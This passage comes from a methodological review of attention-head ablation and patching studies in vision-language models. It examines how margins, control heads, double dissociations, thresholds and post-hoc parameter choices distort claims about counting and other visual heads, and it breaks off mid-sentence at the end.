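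The ablation reduces the margin by the same amount in every image, but accuracy falls nearly three times as much in hard scenes as in easy ones. Many right answers in hard scenes have a margin of less than 1, so the ablation makes them wrong, while most answers in easy scenes have enough margin to stay right. The loss of accuracy is greatest when the mean margin is half of what the ablation removes, as it is in the second row. The difference between the first two rows is therefore not enough to show that the heads specialise in complex scenes.

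In very hard scenes, the distortion reverses, and the drop in accuracy understates how much the heads matter, because the model gets few answers right even with the heads intact. Suppose the heads mattered more there, so that removing them lowered the margins by 2 instead of 1. Accuracy would still fall by only about 7 points, half the loss in easy scenes.

Removing random heads as a control does not solve the problem if the study compares accuracies. Suppose removing random heads lowers every margin by 0.2. Accuracy then falls to 96.4 per cent in easy scenes and 61.8 per cent in hard ones. Removing the chosen heads lowers accuracy by a further 12 points in easy scenes and 31 points in hard ones, although it lowers the margin by a further 0.8 in both.

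Keeping only the images that the intact model answers correctly doesn't fully correct the distortion. The easy and hard sets then both start at 100 per cent accuracy, but the remaining hard images still have smaller margins. After the ablation, the model would still answer 86 per cent of the easy scenes correctly, but only 45 per cent of the hard ones. The filter is useful for excluding objects the model failed to detect, but not for comparing levels of complexity.

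Real margins may not be normally distributed, but a similar distortion will appear whenever margins near zero are more common among hard images than easy ones. Some evidence suggests this happens with larger counts. When Che and colleagues projected Qwen2.5-VL's final vectors for dot images onto a plane, images with one to four dots formed separate clusters, while the clusters for larger numbers overlapped. The redirection results on COCO photographs, sorted by object size, should be read with similar caution because the results for random heads were also much better on large objects.

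### Attention changes at different counts

Sengupta and colleagues come closest to testing an intervention at several levels of complexity. They changed the attention to image tokens for images with textured backgrounds and recorded the results for each range of counts. Because they altered all the heads in a layer at once, their results can't be attributed to particular heads, but the results do show how much the choice of measure matters. The supplement to *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* gives these figures for Qwen3-VL-8B when the attention weights for the image are doubled in every layer and then rescaled to add up to 1.

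| Objects | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, doubled | Relative error, normal | Relative error, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 87% | 25% | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10–20 | 42% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 20–30 | 20% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 30–40 | 12% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 40–50 | 6% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The intervention appears to harm simple or crowded scenes more depending on the measure. Accuracy fell by 62 points on images with the fewest objects and by 3 points on those with the most, but relative error rose by 0.12 with the fewest objects and by 0.24 with the most. Accuracy on crowded images was already so low that it could barely fall further, while the error could keep growing.

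The same intervention can improve one measure and worsen the other. Halving the attention to the image in Kimi reduced its average relative error from 0.14 to 0.09 but lowered its accuracy from 32 to 20 per cent. The samples may be very small, since Kimi's accuracies for 10 to 20 objects are all close to multiples of one fourteenth. If so, a single image could change the accuracy by about seven percentage points.

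Most of the 18 changes that Sengupta and colleagues tried made little difference or did harm. Making every layer attend only to the image reduced both Qwen models' accuracy to zero, presumably because they could no longer read the question. The researchers recommend using object outlines from a separate segmentation model to strengthen attention to the objects and weaken attention to the background, but this doesn't help reliably. In the late layers, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 33 to 35 per cent on the artificial images and from 22 to 26 per cent on FSC-147, a set of photographs with many objects. It made no difference to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and slightly lowered Kimi's accuracy on both sets.

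### Longer descriptions have more room for error

Length also distorts comparisons between counting and description, because a long description has more places to go wrong. Suppose a description makes ten statements, each right with probability 0.98, and a judge model accepts it only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the judge accepts $0.98^{10}$, or 82 per cent, of the descriptions. If an ablation lowers the probability for each statement to 0.95, the judge accepts only 60 per cent, a loss of 22 points. The same drop per statement would lower accuracy on a task with a one-statement answer by only 3 points, from 98 to 95 per cent.

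In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) report a difference of this kind in PaliGemma-3B, a small Google vision-language model. They suppressed the heads that attended most to the image, then had a judge model rate captions and answers to questions.

| Heads suppressed | Captions accepted | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
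| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Unequal starting points can't explain this result, since the score on the questions started lower and still didn't fall. Captioning may rely more on these heads, captions may contain more statements to get wrong, or the model may be able to answer many of the questions without using much detail from the image. Shanbhag and colleagues used only 100 to 200 images, so the smaller changes could be due to chance, and their description of the experiment doesn't mention control heads. The fall from 83 to 66 per cent is large enough to take seriously, but removing any 20 heads could have the same effect.

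### Making the comparison fair

No published study appears to have ablated individual attention heads while increasing image complexity in steps. Che and colleagues came closest. They ranked heads by how much mean ablation reduced the logits, first on dot images and then on photographs from PixMo-Count, and report that the top 20 heads were similar in both sets. Differences in baseline accuracy matter less here because they measured logits and ranked the heads within each set. However, each set used its own average for the ablation, and an average over varied photographs may remove more than an average over dot images. Comparing only two kinds of image also can't show which component of complexity matters.

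A better experiment would change one component of scene complexity and keep the answer the same. To test the effect of object variety, the images could show six circles, three circles and three squares, or two each of three shapes, always with the question "How many shapes are there?" The right answer is always "6", so the number of objects and the length of the answer stay constant. The same shapes could then appear on different backgrounds, with a question that makes clear what to count.

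The main result should be the change in margin for each image, alongside the same change for control heads and the resulting accuracy. If removing the chosen heads lowers the margin by 1 on every kind of image, there is no sign that they specialise in complex scenes, whatever happens to accuracy. The final normalisation can also distort logits, so the result is worth checking on easy and hard images that had similar margins before the ablation. Matching only the average accuracy is weaker, because two sets can have the same accuracy but different numbers of images near the decision boundary.

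When a study publishes only accuracies, readers can convert them back to average margins with the inverse of $\Phi$. In the invented example, the falls from 97.7 to 84.1 per cent and from 69.1 to 30.9 per cent both convert to a shift of 1. This works only if the margins are roughly normal and equally spread in both sets of scenes. If the margins in the hard scenes had a spread of 2 instead of 1, the same shift would have lowered accuracy there by 20 points rather than 38.

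For descriptions, the experimenter can ask for the same number of objects in every image and score each object separately. If the study is about free descriptions, the experimenter should measure object recall and the share of statements that are correct, rather than give the whole text a single score. Comparing only the first object in each description would keep an early mistake from being counted several times, but would miss heads that matter only for moving on to the next object.

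## Telling counting heads from heads that serve vision in general

If removing a set of heads makes a model miscount, those heads may add up objects, carry all kinds of information from the image to the text, or help the model write any number. Comparing simple and complex scenes doesn't separate these possibilities, because the model needs all three abilities for both. An experimenter also has to test what the model can still do without the heads.

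### Dissociations in patients with brain damage

Neurologists have long faced the same problem with injured brains. In the 1860s, Paul Broca described patients with damage to the left frontal lobe who understood speech but could hardly speak. In 1874, Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back who spoke fluently but understood little. Each pattern is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and largely spares another. Together they form a double dissociation, a term the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955.

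A single dissociation is weak evidence of specialisation because one task may be harder than the other. Mild general damage could impair only the harder task, just as the same loss of margin can reduce accuracy more in hard scenes than in easy ones. A double dissociation can rule out this explanation.

| Heads removed | Counting | Naming colours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% |
| Set A | 55% | 90% |
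| Set B | 85% | 60% |

In the table, the model counts worse without set A than without set B, but names colours worse without B than without A. The total amount of damage alone can't explain both results, because removing the more damaging set would then lower accuracy more on both tasks. Each comparison is between two results on the same task, so it doesn't matter which task is harder.

The table still doesn't show that set A serves only counting. Suppose removing A lowers the margin by 0.6 in counting and 0.4 in colour naming, while removing B lowers it by 0.4 in counting and 0.6 in colour naming. The results would cross over in the same way, even though both tasks use both sets. A double dissociation shows only that the sets contribute to the two tasks in different proportions.

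The psychologist David Plaut raised a related objection in 1995, using an artificial network that pronounced words via their meaning. The network had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words, yet damage in one place mainly impaired abstract words, and severe damage in another mainly impaired concrete ones. Lesions of the same size also had different effects, so a researcher who picks two striking cases out of many could find a dissociation that is mostly due to chance.

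Models are easier to study than patients, because an experimenter can remove the same heads before every task and restore them afterwards. However, backup heads can hide the effect of the removal in one task but not in the other. Removing a set of 20 heads may also impair two tasks because ten of the heads serve one task and the other ten serve the second. The set would then look general-purpose even if every head in it were specialised, so it helps to repeat the test with smaller groups.

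### Control heads and control tasks

Each control set should be drawn at random with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set, because removing heads in some layers disrupts almost any answer. If the chosen set were no different from a random one, there would still be a $1/(n+1)$ probability that removing it did more harm than removing each of the $n$ random sets. An experimenter therefore needs at least 19 random sets to bring this probability down to 5 per cent, and 99 for 1 per cent.

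A stricter control for counting would remove other heads from the same layers that attend to the image as strongly as the chosen heads do. If this harms counting just as much, the chosen heads may differ from random ones only in how strongly they attend to the image.

To compare tasks, let $d(H,T)$ be the average margin the model loses on task *T* when the experimenter removes head set *H*. The loss can then be measured against the losses from random sets *R*:

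$$z(H,T) = \frac{d(H,T) - \mathrm{mean}_R\, d(R,T)}{\mathrm{sd}_R\, d(R,T)}$$

A *z* of 4 for counting and 0.3 for colour naming would mean that the chosen heads matter far more than random ones for counting, but hardly more for colour naming. The raw losses are still worth reporting, because *z* can be large even when the loss is small if all random sets have nearly the same effect on a task.

Each control task should share some steps with counting. The next table lists possible tasks and what it would suggest if removing the heads impaired each task as well as counting.

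| Control task | Example | What the heads may do if it suffers too |
|---|---|---|
| Another question about the same image | "What colour are the dots?" | Carry visual information in general |
| Reading a number in an image | A picture of the digit 3 | Turn visual information into a number word |
| Counting in text | "apple, apple, apple" | Count, whatever the source |
| Arithmetic in text | "What is 2 + 1?" | Write numbers |
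| Another question in text | "What is the capital of France?" | Help with answers in general |

Asking what colour the dots are is a good comparison for asking how many there are, since both questions can use the same image and need only a one-word answer. The colour has to vary between images, or the model could answer "black" without using the image. If the image comes before the question, removing a head at the image positions changes the same vectors for both questions, so any difference in the loss comes from how the model later uses those vectors.

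The text-only tasks matter most for heads that act late. The three leading heads that Che and colleagues found in layer 26 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B probably strengthen a finished count or turn it into a number word. If removing them also made the model fail at 2 + 1, "number-writing heads" would be a better name than "counting heads". Running the text-only tasks both without an image and with a blank one would help, because leaving out the image also shortens the input considerably.

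### Locating and recognising objects

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) compared two visual tasks by looking for the heads that LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B use to locate an object and to recognise it. The model locates an object by writing the coordinates of a box around it, and recognises it by listing the objects in the image. Each test photograph comes from COCO and contains only one object of the category in question, so neither task involves counting.

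To rank the heads, Schaumlöffel and colleagues took 50 photographs and made a copy of each in which they erased the object and filled in the background. They then copied one head's output at a time from the original run into the run on the edited copy. With *P* for perplexity, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability, a head's score is

$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

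As with the logit difference, a score of 1 means full recovery. For recognition, they replaced the list with a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a dog in the image?", because a model can list objects in any order. In a separate check, the models answered "yes" to this type of question for 56 to 70 per cent of erased objects. If a model also answers "yes" for the edited copy, the score's denominator is close to zero and the score becomes unstable. The recognition ranking may therefore be less reliable than the location ranking.

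For both tasks, the high-scoring heads are mostly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. The table shows how many heads are among the top 50 for both tasks. The last column is a rough upper limit on how many would be shared by chance, calculated as if all 50 heads for each task were in those layers.

| Model | Shared heads | Expected by chance, whole backbone | Expected by chance, those layers only |
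|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 | 2.4 | 13 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 15 | 1.6 | 10 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18 | 2.2 | 11 |

Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the two tasks rely on largely distinct heads. Only one or two heads are in the top ten for both tasks, but the overlap in the top 50 is more than eight times what chance would produce across the whole backbone. Much of this overlap could arise because both tasks use the same layers, though it also exceeds the stricter chance level.

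Schaumlöffel and colleagues then set the outputs of the heads to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how well the model could still locate objects. Removing either the location heads or the recognition heads made it substantially worse. Removing heads with scores near zero had only a slight effect, even when many were removed. They infer that the models first recognise an object and then work out where it is.

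The study has two sets of heads and two tasks, but it reports only location accuracy after removing heads, so it doesn't test for a double dissociation. Removing the location heads could have hurt recognition just as much. The effect of removing the recognition heads is also hard to interpret, because in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 20 of the top 50 recognition heads are also among the top 50 location heads. Removing only the other 30 recognition heads would better test the proposed order.

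The control heads are also a weak comparison. Schaumlöffel and colleagues chose them because patching them had almost no effect, which is true of nearly all heads outside the most active layers. The comparison therefore shows that the top-ranked heads matter more than heads with almost no effect, but not that they matter more than random heads from their own layers.

The same study found a clearer dissociation by shuffling all the image tokens. InternVL's accuracy at locating objects fell from 72.6 to 4.7 per cent, but its accuracy at recognising them fell only from 83.3 to 81.2 per cent. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, location accuracy fell from 35.3 to 1.9 per cent while recognition accuracy rose from 58.1 to 62.4 per cent. A difference in difficulty between the two tasks can hardly explain such a gap.

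This is only a single dissociation, however, because the study found no change that impaired recognition while sparing location. Replacing the object's own tokens with an average impaired both, reducing InternVL's accuracy to 11.3 per cent for location and 33.2 per cent for recognition. Putting the tokens in random order also changes the information that reaches the heads, not the heads themselves. It shows that only the location task depends on where the tokens are, but the same heads could still serve both tasks.

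### Captions and questions in PaliGemma

Shanbhag and colleagues found that PaliGemma-3B's captions got worse without the 20 heads that attend most to the image, but its answers to questions did not. This looks like a single dissociation between captioning and question answering.

It is unclear whether these questions tested counting. The study's general prompt is "How many objects are in the image?", and Shanbhag and colleagues give no other prompt when they describe the ablation. But the typical mistake they describe is naming a common object instead of the one in the image, which would be a strange answer to that question. The scores are therefore not a usable measure of counting accuracy.

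How much the changes mean depends on the sample, which was only 100 to 200 images. For two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on *n* separate images, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Accepted answers rose from 68 to 72 per cent with five or ten heads removed. With 100 images per condition, the standard error of that difference is about 6.5 points, so the rise is only 0.6 standard errors and is no evidence that removing heads helps the model answer questions. Accepted captions fell from 83 to 66 per cent with 20 heads removed. The standard error of that difference is about 6.0 points, so the fall is 2.8 standard errors and is unlikely to be chance.

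If Shanbhag and colleagues used the same images before and after the ablation, the formula is only approximate, because the standard error then depends on how many images changed in each direction. For the captions, the fall would be between about 2.5 and 4.5 standard errors. For the questions, the strongest possible evidence of an improvement would be four answers getting better and none getting worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would still go in the same direction one time in eight.

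A dissociation requires a further comparison, between the two losses. Captions lost 17 points and answers lost none, and the standard error of that difference is about 9 points if all the samples are separate. The difference is thus 1.9 standard errors with 100 images per condition and 2.7 with 200. The evidence that removing these heads harms captions is stronger than the evidence that it harms captions more than answers. (Shanbhag and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically vary the type of question.)

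The lack of control heads matters more because PaliGemma-3B's backbone has only 18 layers with eight heads each, so 20 heads are 14 per cent of the total. The methods section also lists tests with 5, 20 and 50 heads, but the results give scores for 5, 10 and 20. The only result for 50 heads, more than a third of the total, is a remark that the captions became more generic.

### Counting heads that also matter for other tasks

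Che and colleagues checked whether the heads important for counting were also important for naming a colour or a shape, judging spatial relations, answering general questions about images and solving mathematical problems with pictures. They ranked heads for these tasks by mean ablation, as they had for dots and photographs, and again took the top 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

They measured the overlap between two lists, *A* and *B*, with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of different heads on the two lists together. If two lists of 20 share *s* heads, this is

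$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{s}{40 - s}$$

Che and colleagues report that the overlap between counting and the tasks that require more reasoning is above 33 per cent. A Jaccard index of one third means that ten heads are shared, since 10/30 is 1/3. Half of the heads on the counting list are then also on the other task's list. (They describe the result as counting sharing over 33 per cent of its critical heads, which taken literally could mean only seven heads and an index of 0.21.)

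Two lists of 20 heads drawn at random from 784 would share about 0.5 heads on average. That baseline is too low, because important heads tend to come from the same layers. If both lists were spread over the layers like the 20 leading heads from the patching experiment, they would share about two heads by chance, which is still far fewer than ten.

Che and colleagues think the overlap helps explain why training on counting also improved other skills, and they regard counting as a building block of visual reasoning. The overlap also means that many of the heads they found are not specific to counting. These heads could carry visual details to the end of the prompt, which all these tasks require. In the mathematical problems, they could also help to write numbers. Every task includes an image, so the comparison can't separate heads that process visual information from heads that help produce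 answers.

The list for colours overlapped little with the others, which Che and colleagues attribute to colour naming being purely perceptual. If they are right, this is evidence that some of the shared heads do more than pass on visual information. But the list may be unreliable. If colour naming is so easy that removing any single head barely changes the logits, small random differences would determine which 20 heads rank highest, and the list would overlap little with any other.

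The experimenters could check this by dividing the colour images into two halves and making a list from each. If each colour list shared only one head with the counting list, the difference would be convincing if the two colour lists shared 15 heads with each other, but would mean little if they shared only two. The similar lists from dots and photographs already provide a similar check for counting.

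### Heads that recur across tasks

Golovanevsky and colleagues looked for heads that matter whatever the task. Besides the matched image pairs described earlier, they used pairs of questions with different answer options. They patched each head between the two members of a pair and called it "universal" if its effect was consistently more than two standard deviations above the average. The three tasks were identifying the subject, verb or object of a scene; the state of an object; and the emotion on a face.

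In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the paper lists 12 universal heads for changes to the image, two for changes to the text and seven for both. One of the seven is head 7 of layer 28 in the paper's table but head 2 of that layer in its main text. Chance alone can't explain the lists, because if effects were normally distributed and unrelated between tasks, a head would have about a one in 80,000 probability of exceeding the threshold in all three.

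But the tasks share a two-option question format as well as a need for vision. A universal head might therefore help the model choose between words in the prompt, such as "happy" and "angry" in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" The seven heads that matter for both image and text attend to images in a way that fits a general role. Golovanevsky and colleagues found that these heads avoid a few uninformative patches that attract most of the other heads' attention and spread their own attention evenly over the rest, rather than picking out the relevant object.

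None of the three tasks is counting, but Che and colleagues also searched for counting heads in this model, LLaVA, and found the most important ones in layers 14 and 22. Two of the universal heads for images are in layer 14, and one for text is in layer 22. Layer 14 is also in the range where Schaumlöffel and colleagues found most of the heads for locating and recognising objects. Che and colleagues do not list individual counting heads for LLaVA, so it is unclear whether any of them are among these heads. Comparing them would be easy and could show that some supposed counting heads in LLaVA are universal ones.

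A head's role can also change with the input. In BLIP, which passes image information to text tokens through separate attention layers, head 3 of layer 5 usually attends away from the object named in the text. On pictures of faces, it instead reduces attention to uninformative patches. Its role on one set of images would therefore not reliably predict its role on the other, even though patching it has a large effect on both.

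### Heads with several jobs

A head can even do seemingly unrelated things. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining what a head does across a wide range of texts. One of its examples is an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model. Previous work had found that this head helps calculate the length of a line of text by counting characters, so researchers could have labeled it a counting head.

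Luger and colleagues found three separate patterns in its attention:

- At the end of a line, it attends to the end of an earlier line, which is the behaviour already known.
- In a year such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776", it attends from the second part to the first.
- In a long word that the model reads in pieces, such as "interpret" and "ability", it attends from the later piece to the earlier one.

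The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for line lengths, years and long words, so the distinction isn't just in the researchers' labels. Removing the head could impair the model's handling of both line lengths and years. An experimenter who tested only those two might conclude that the head handles numbers in general, which wouldn't explain the long words.

Another head in the same model appears to find whatever content the model is about to repeat, such as the right answer or the next speaker in a dialogue. It had seemed to select the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced. The head's original name was too narrow. The line-length head differs in having several jobs that no single name covers.

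These examples involve text only, but the same could be true of counting heads, which researchers have mostly studied on dots and simple shapes. If removing a whole head impairs two tasks, the head could be doing one general job or two unrelated ones. Luger and colleagues would like to see such a head split into several, each with one behaviour, that together reproduce the original output. Nobody has yet done this for the line-length head.

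Patching a head is a narrower intervention than removing it, because patching changes only what differs between two images. The experimenter can patch a head between images that differ only in the number of dots, and then between images that differ only in the dots' colour. If both patches move the answer to the value in the source image, the head carries both number and colour. If only the number patch does, the head is a better candidate for a counting head, even if removing it would also impair colour naming.

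## Choosing parameters after seeing the results

Every experiment on attention heads involves decisions that no theory settles, such as how many heads to remove and what to replace their output with. Researchers often make these decisions after a first look at the results. This tends to favour the settings with the clearest effect, and part of that effect may be chance that won't repeat on new images. The table shows how much nine of these decisions can change a result.

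| Decision | Example | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads (K) | Redirection works in 36.0% of cases with 5 gaze heads, 83.1% with 100 | Gandikota and Bau |
| Threshold | 43 counting heads above 0.05, 13 above 0.1 | Che and colleagues |
| Layers and control heads | Control heads score 14.6% or 38.6%, depending on where they come from | Gandikota and Bau |
| Replacement value | Rankings from zeros and from matched sentences correlate at 0.590 | Li and Janson |
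| Token | Removing 20 heads leaves 20.4% accuracy if the ranking uses attention from the answer, 51.1% if from the prompt | Park and colleagues |
| Prompt | 64.7% to 83.1% across five wordings | Gandikota and Bau |
| Images | The same model counts 76% of dot images and 54% of polygon images correctly | Che and colleagues |
| Metric | The same change lowers the relative error and also the accuracy | Sengupta and colleagues |
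| Judge | The order of panels correlates with the plan at 0.87 or 0.59 | Gandikota and Bau |

With just two reasonable options for each decision, there would be 512 versions of the same experiment.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that even a researcher who runs a single analysis can raise the chance of a false alarm if the details of the analysis depend on the data. Suppose removing some heads leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the mean absolute error. The researcher reports the error, but would have reported accuracy instead if it had fallen. If each measure had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the two were independent, the chance of a false alarm on at least one would be 9.75 per cent. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) extends the point to how the data are prepared, which in a counting study would include how to score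 replies without a readable number.

Researchers can choose parameters after seeing the results without being dishonest. *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, warns that researchers who know they haven't cheated may wrongly conclude that their methods are fine.

### Choosing heads and testing them on the same images

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis, or "double dipping", as using the same data to select something and then to test it. In a study of attention heads, this means ranking the heads and measuring the effect of the top ones on the same images.

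Suppose none of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B helps with counting. Removing one would still change the model's margin a little, up on some images and down on others, so its average effect on 100 images would rarely be exactly zero. If an experimenter tests each head at the 5 per cent level, the expected number of false finds is

$$784 \times 0.05 = 39.2$$

To keep the chance of even one false positive at about 5 per cent, the experimenter would have to test each head at a level of 0.05/784, or 0.000064. A head would then need an effect of about 3.8 standard errors to pass a one-sided test, instead of 1.6.

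The 39 heads would also look convincing as a group. If the standard error of each head's effect is 0.02 logits, the heads that pass the test will show an average loss of 0.041 logits, because heads pass only if noise happens to make their measured loss large. If their effects are additive, removing all 39 causes a loss of 1.6 logits on the original images and an average loss of zero on new ones. Comparing them with random heads would not reveal the mistake, because removing 39 random heads would cause almost no loss on either set of images.

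Selecting images can distort results in a similar way. Suppose a model counts correctly in 75 of 100 images, and an intervention turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. Accuracy stays at 75 per cent. But if the experimenter keeps only the images the model got right before the intervention, accuracy appears to fall from 100 to 93 per cent. Experimenters have good reasons to select images this way, but they then need to test control heads on the same images.

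Neuroscientists face these problems with brain recordings. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an early study whose researchers openly said that they chose their time windows after inspecting the data. More often, researchers alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests for months and lose track of which came first. Choosing which layers to test after studying a heat map of all the heads creates much the same problem. Neuroscientists may also fail to correct for the number of tests they run. None of the 86 brain-imaging studies reviewed in *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia* did so, although they reported between 1 and 64 analyses each.

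### Keeping the best of several settings

Researchers can find heads using images outside the test set and still use the test images to choose K, the prompt or the strength of the intervention. The heads may be genuine, but the reported score will probably be too high.

Suppose 12 settings all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the experimenter tests each one on its own 100 images. The standard error of each result is then 4 points. The best of *n* equally good, independent settings will on average score

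$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] = \mu + m_n\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the true accuracy, $\sigma$ the standard error and $m_n$ the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 settings, $m_n$ is 1.63, so the best one looks 6.5 points too good.

| Settings tried | $m_n$ | Expected excess with a standard error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 points |
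| 12 | 1.63 | 6.5 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9.0 points |

In practice, the excess is usually smaller. Researchers tend to test all settings on the same images, so chance affects the results in similar ways. With a correlation of 0.5 between the results, the excess for 12 settings falls to 4.6 points. Luck also adds little if one setting is clearly better than the rest, because that setting would be chosen anyway. More test data reduces the excess too. With 3,000 independent cases instead of 100, it would be 1.2 points.

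Tuning is most misleading when it benefits only one side of a comparison. If researchers try 12 parameter settings for the chosen heads but only one for random heads, the difference between them is about 6.5 points too large. Trying all 12 settings for the random heads too, and comparing each group's best result, would remove most of this advantage.

### The threshold for counting heads

Che and colleagues set the threshold for identifying counting heads at 0.05 "based on the overall distribution" of the scores. This threshold is an amount of change in logits, not a significance level, so it does not limit false positives. They also don't report checking the 43 heads on a second set of image pairs.

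The number of the 43 heads that could have been included by chance depends on how much a head's effect varies between image pairs, which the paper does not report. The following table shows how many of 784 heads with no true effect would exceed 0.05 over 100 pairs if their measured effects all varied equally.

| Spread between pairs (logits) | Standard error over 100 pairs | Useless heads above 0.05 |
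|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Practically none |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 37 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since many heads may have hardly any effect on any image. Still, a moderate change in the spread is enough to take the list from nearly all signal to possibly mostly noise. Noise would not explain the three leading heads in any row, because their scores are above 0.7, which is at least 23 standard errors.

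The number of heads on the list depends as much on the threshold as on the model. If the published scores and the count of 43 come from the same experiment, raising the threshold to 0.1 would leave 13 heads, and raising it to 0.2 would leave eight. Che and colleagues add further cut-offs to sort the heads into types. The first keeps only heads that give more than 40 per cent of their attention to the image, which excludes the three leading heads.

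Looking at the distribution is a reasonable way to decide which heads to study next. But the claim that 5.5 per cent of the heads are critical for counting needs either a justified threshold or a plot of how the percentage changes with the threshold.

### The number of gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau found their gaze heads on one set of comic strips and tested them on another, so their selection of heads is not circular. However, they chose the number of heads, K, by comparing different values on the same 500 test strips that gave their headline result of 83.1 per cent. The table shows how often redirection succeeded in Qwen3-VL-8B.

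| K | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.0% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 15.3% |
| 75 | 76.3% | 13.5% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| 125 | 79.4% | 13.3% |
| 150 | 75.6% | 14.5% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 14.5% |

Luck in choosing K can explain only a small part of the 83.1 per cent. Each result covers 3,000 cases, six for each strip. The standard error is about 0.7 points if the cases are independent and 1.7 points if all six cases in a strip succeed or fail together. If all eight settings were equally good, the best would look 1.0 to 2.4 points too good on average. They clearly aren't equally good, so the actual bias should be smaller. The main finding also doesn't depend on choosing a K of 100, because redirection works in at least 63 per cent of cases with any tested K from 50 to 200, while the random heads stay below the chance level of 16.7 per cent throughout.

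Choosing K = 100 didn't put the rival lists at a disadvantage either. Image Heads and Localization Heads also did best with 100 heads, out of the five values of K that Gandikota and Bau tried for them.

But 83.1 per cent is also the highest result among the five wordings and among the five intervention strengths tested. Redirection succeeded in 79.8 per cent of cases at both δ = 10 and δ = 100, 76.8 per cent at 1,000 and 83.1 per cent at 10,000. The last two settings should give almost identical attention weights in exact arithmetic, because the chosen panel already gets practically all the attention at 1,000. Puzzlingly, their success rates differ by 6.3 points, far more than sampling error would produce.

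Rounding could be the cause. The model ran in bfloat16, a number format that stores values near 10,000 in steps of 64 and values near 1,000 in steps of 4 to 8. At the highest strength, rounding would erase nearly all differences between tokens within the panel, so the heads would spread their attention evenly over it. If so, part of the headline result is a side effect of the number format. If rounding isn't the cause, results in this experiment can shift by several points for unknown reasons, and the 3.7-point lead of K = 100 over K = 125 means little.

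The best K differs greatly between models. The last column of the next table gives the best result for random heads at any K in the sweep, so that their K is also chosen after seeing the results.

| Model | Best K | Gaze heads, best K | Gaze heads, K = 100 | Random heads, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6% | 46.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9% | 70.3% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 83.1% | 15.3% |
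| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2% | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 68.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 46.0% | 40.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 24.7% | 14.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Comparing the best results on both sides reduces the lead over random heads by 9 to 12 points in four models and by less than 2 points in the other six. The reduction matters most for InternVL3.5, where the lead shrinks from 31.7 to 22.0 points. In the other three of these four models, Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, the lead is still more than 55 points.

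Using K = 100 for every model would have been a poor rule, because 100 heads are 22 per cent of the heads in the 2B model and 2.4 per cent of those in the 32B model. Gandikota and Bau suggest that the best K grows with the total number of heads. But the best share ranges from about 2 to 12 per cent across the Qwen3-VL sizes, and the 4B and 8B models have the same number of heads but do best at different values of K. Fixing the share at the 8B model's 8.7 per cent would have meant using 356 heads in the 32B model, which would probably have scored between 63 and 69 per cent. The 2B model would have used 39 heads and might have lost much of its lead.

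Some of these results also seem to use fewer cases than the 3,000 Gandikota and Bau state. In the full sweep for the five models from Ovis1.5 to LLaVA-NeXT, every percentage ends in .0, .3 or .7, as it would with 300 cases. The decimals for the 32B model fit 600 cases. With 300 cases, the standard error is nearly 3 points even if the cases are independent, so luck in choosing K matters more in these five models than in the 8B model. In Qwen2-VL-7B, adding ten heads to the best 90 appears to lower the result by 10.9 points. But the result at 90 does not fit 300 cases, so the two figures probably come from different samples, and the sharp peak may not be real.

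### Separate images for ranking, tuning and reporting

*How VLMs Plan What's Next*, by Gandikota, Bau and two colleagues, avoids the problem with a three-way split. For each step, the researchers

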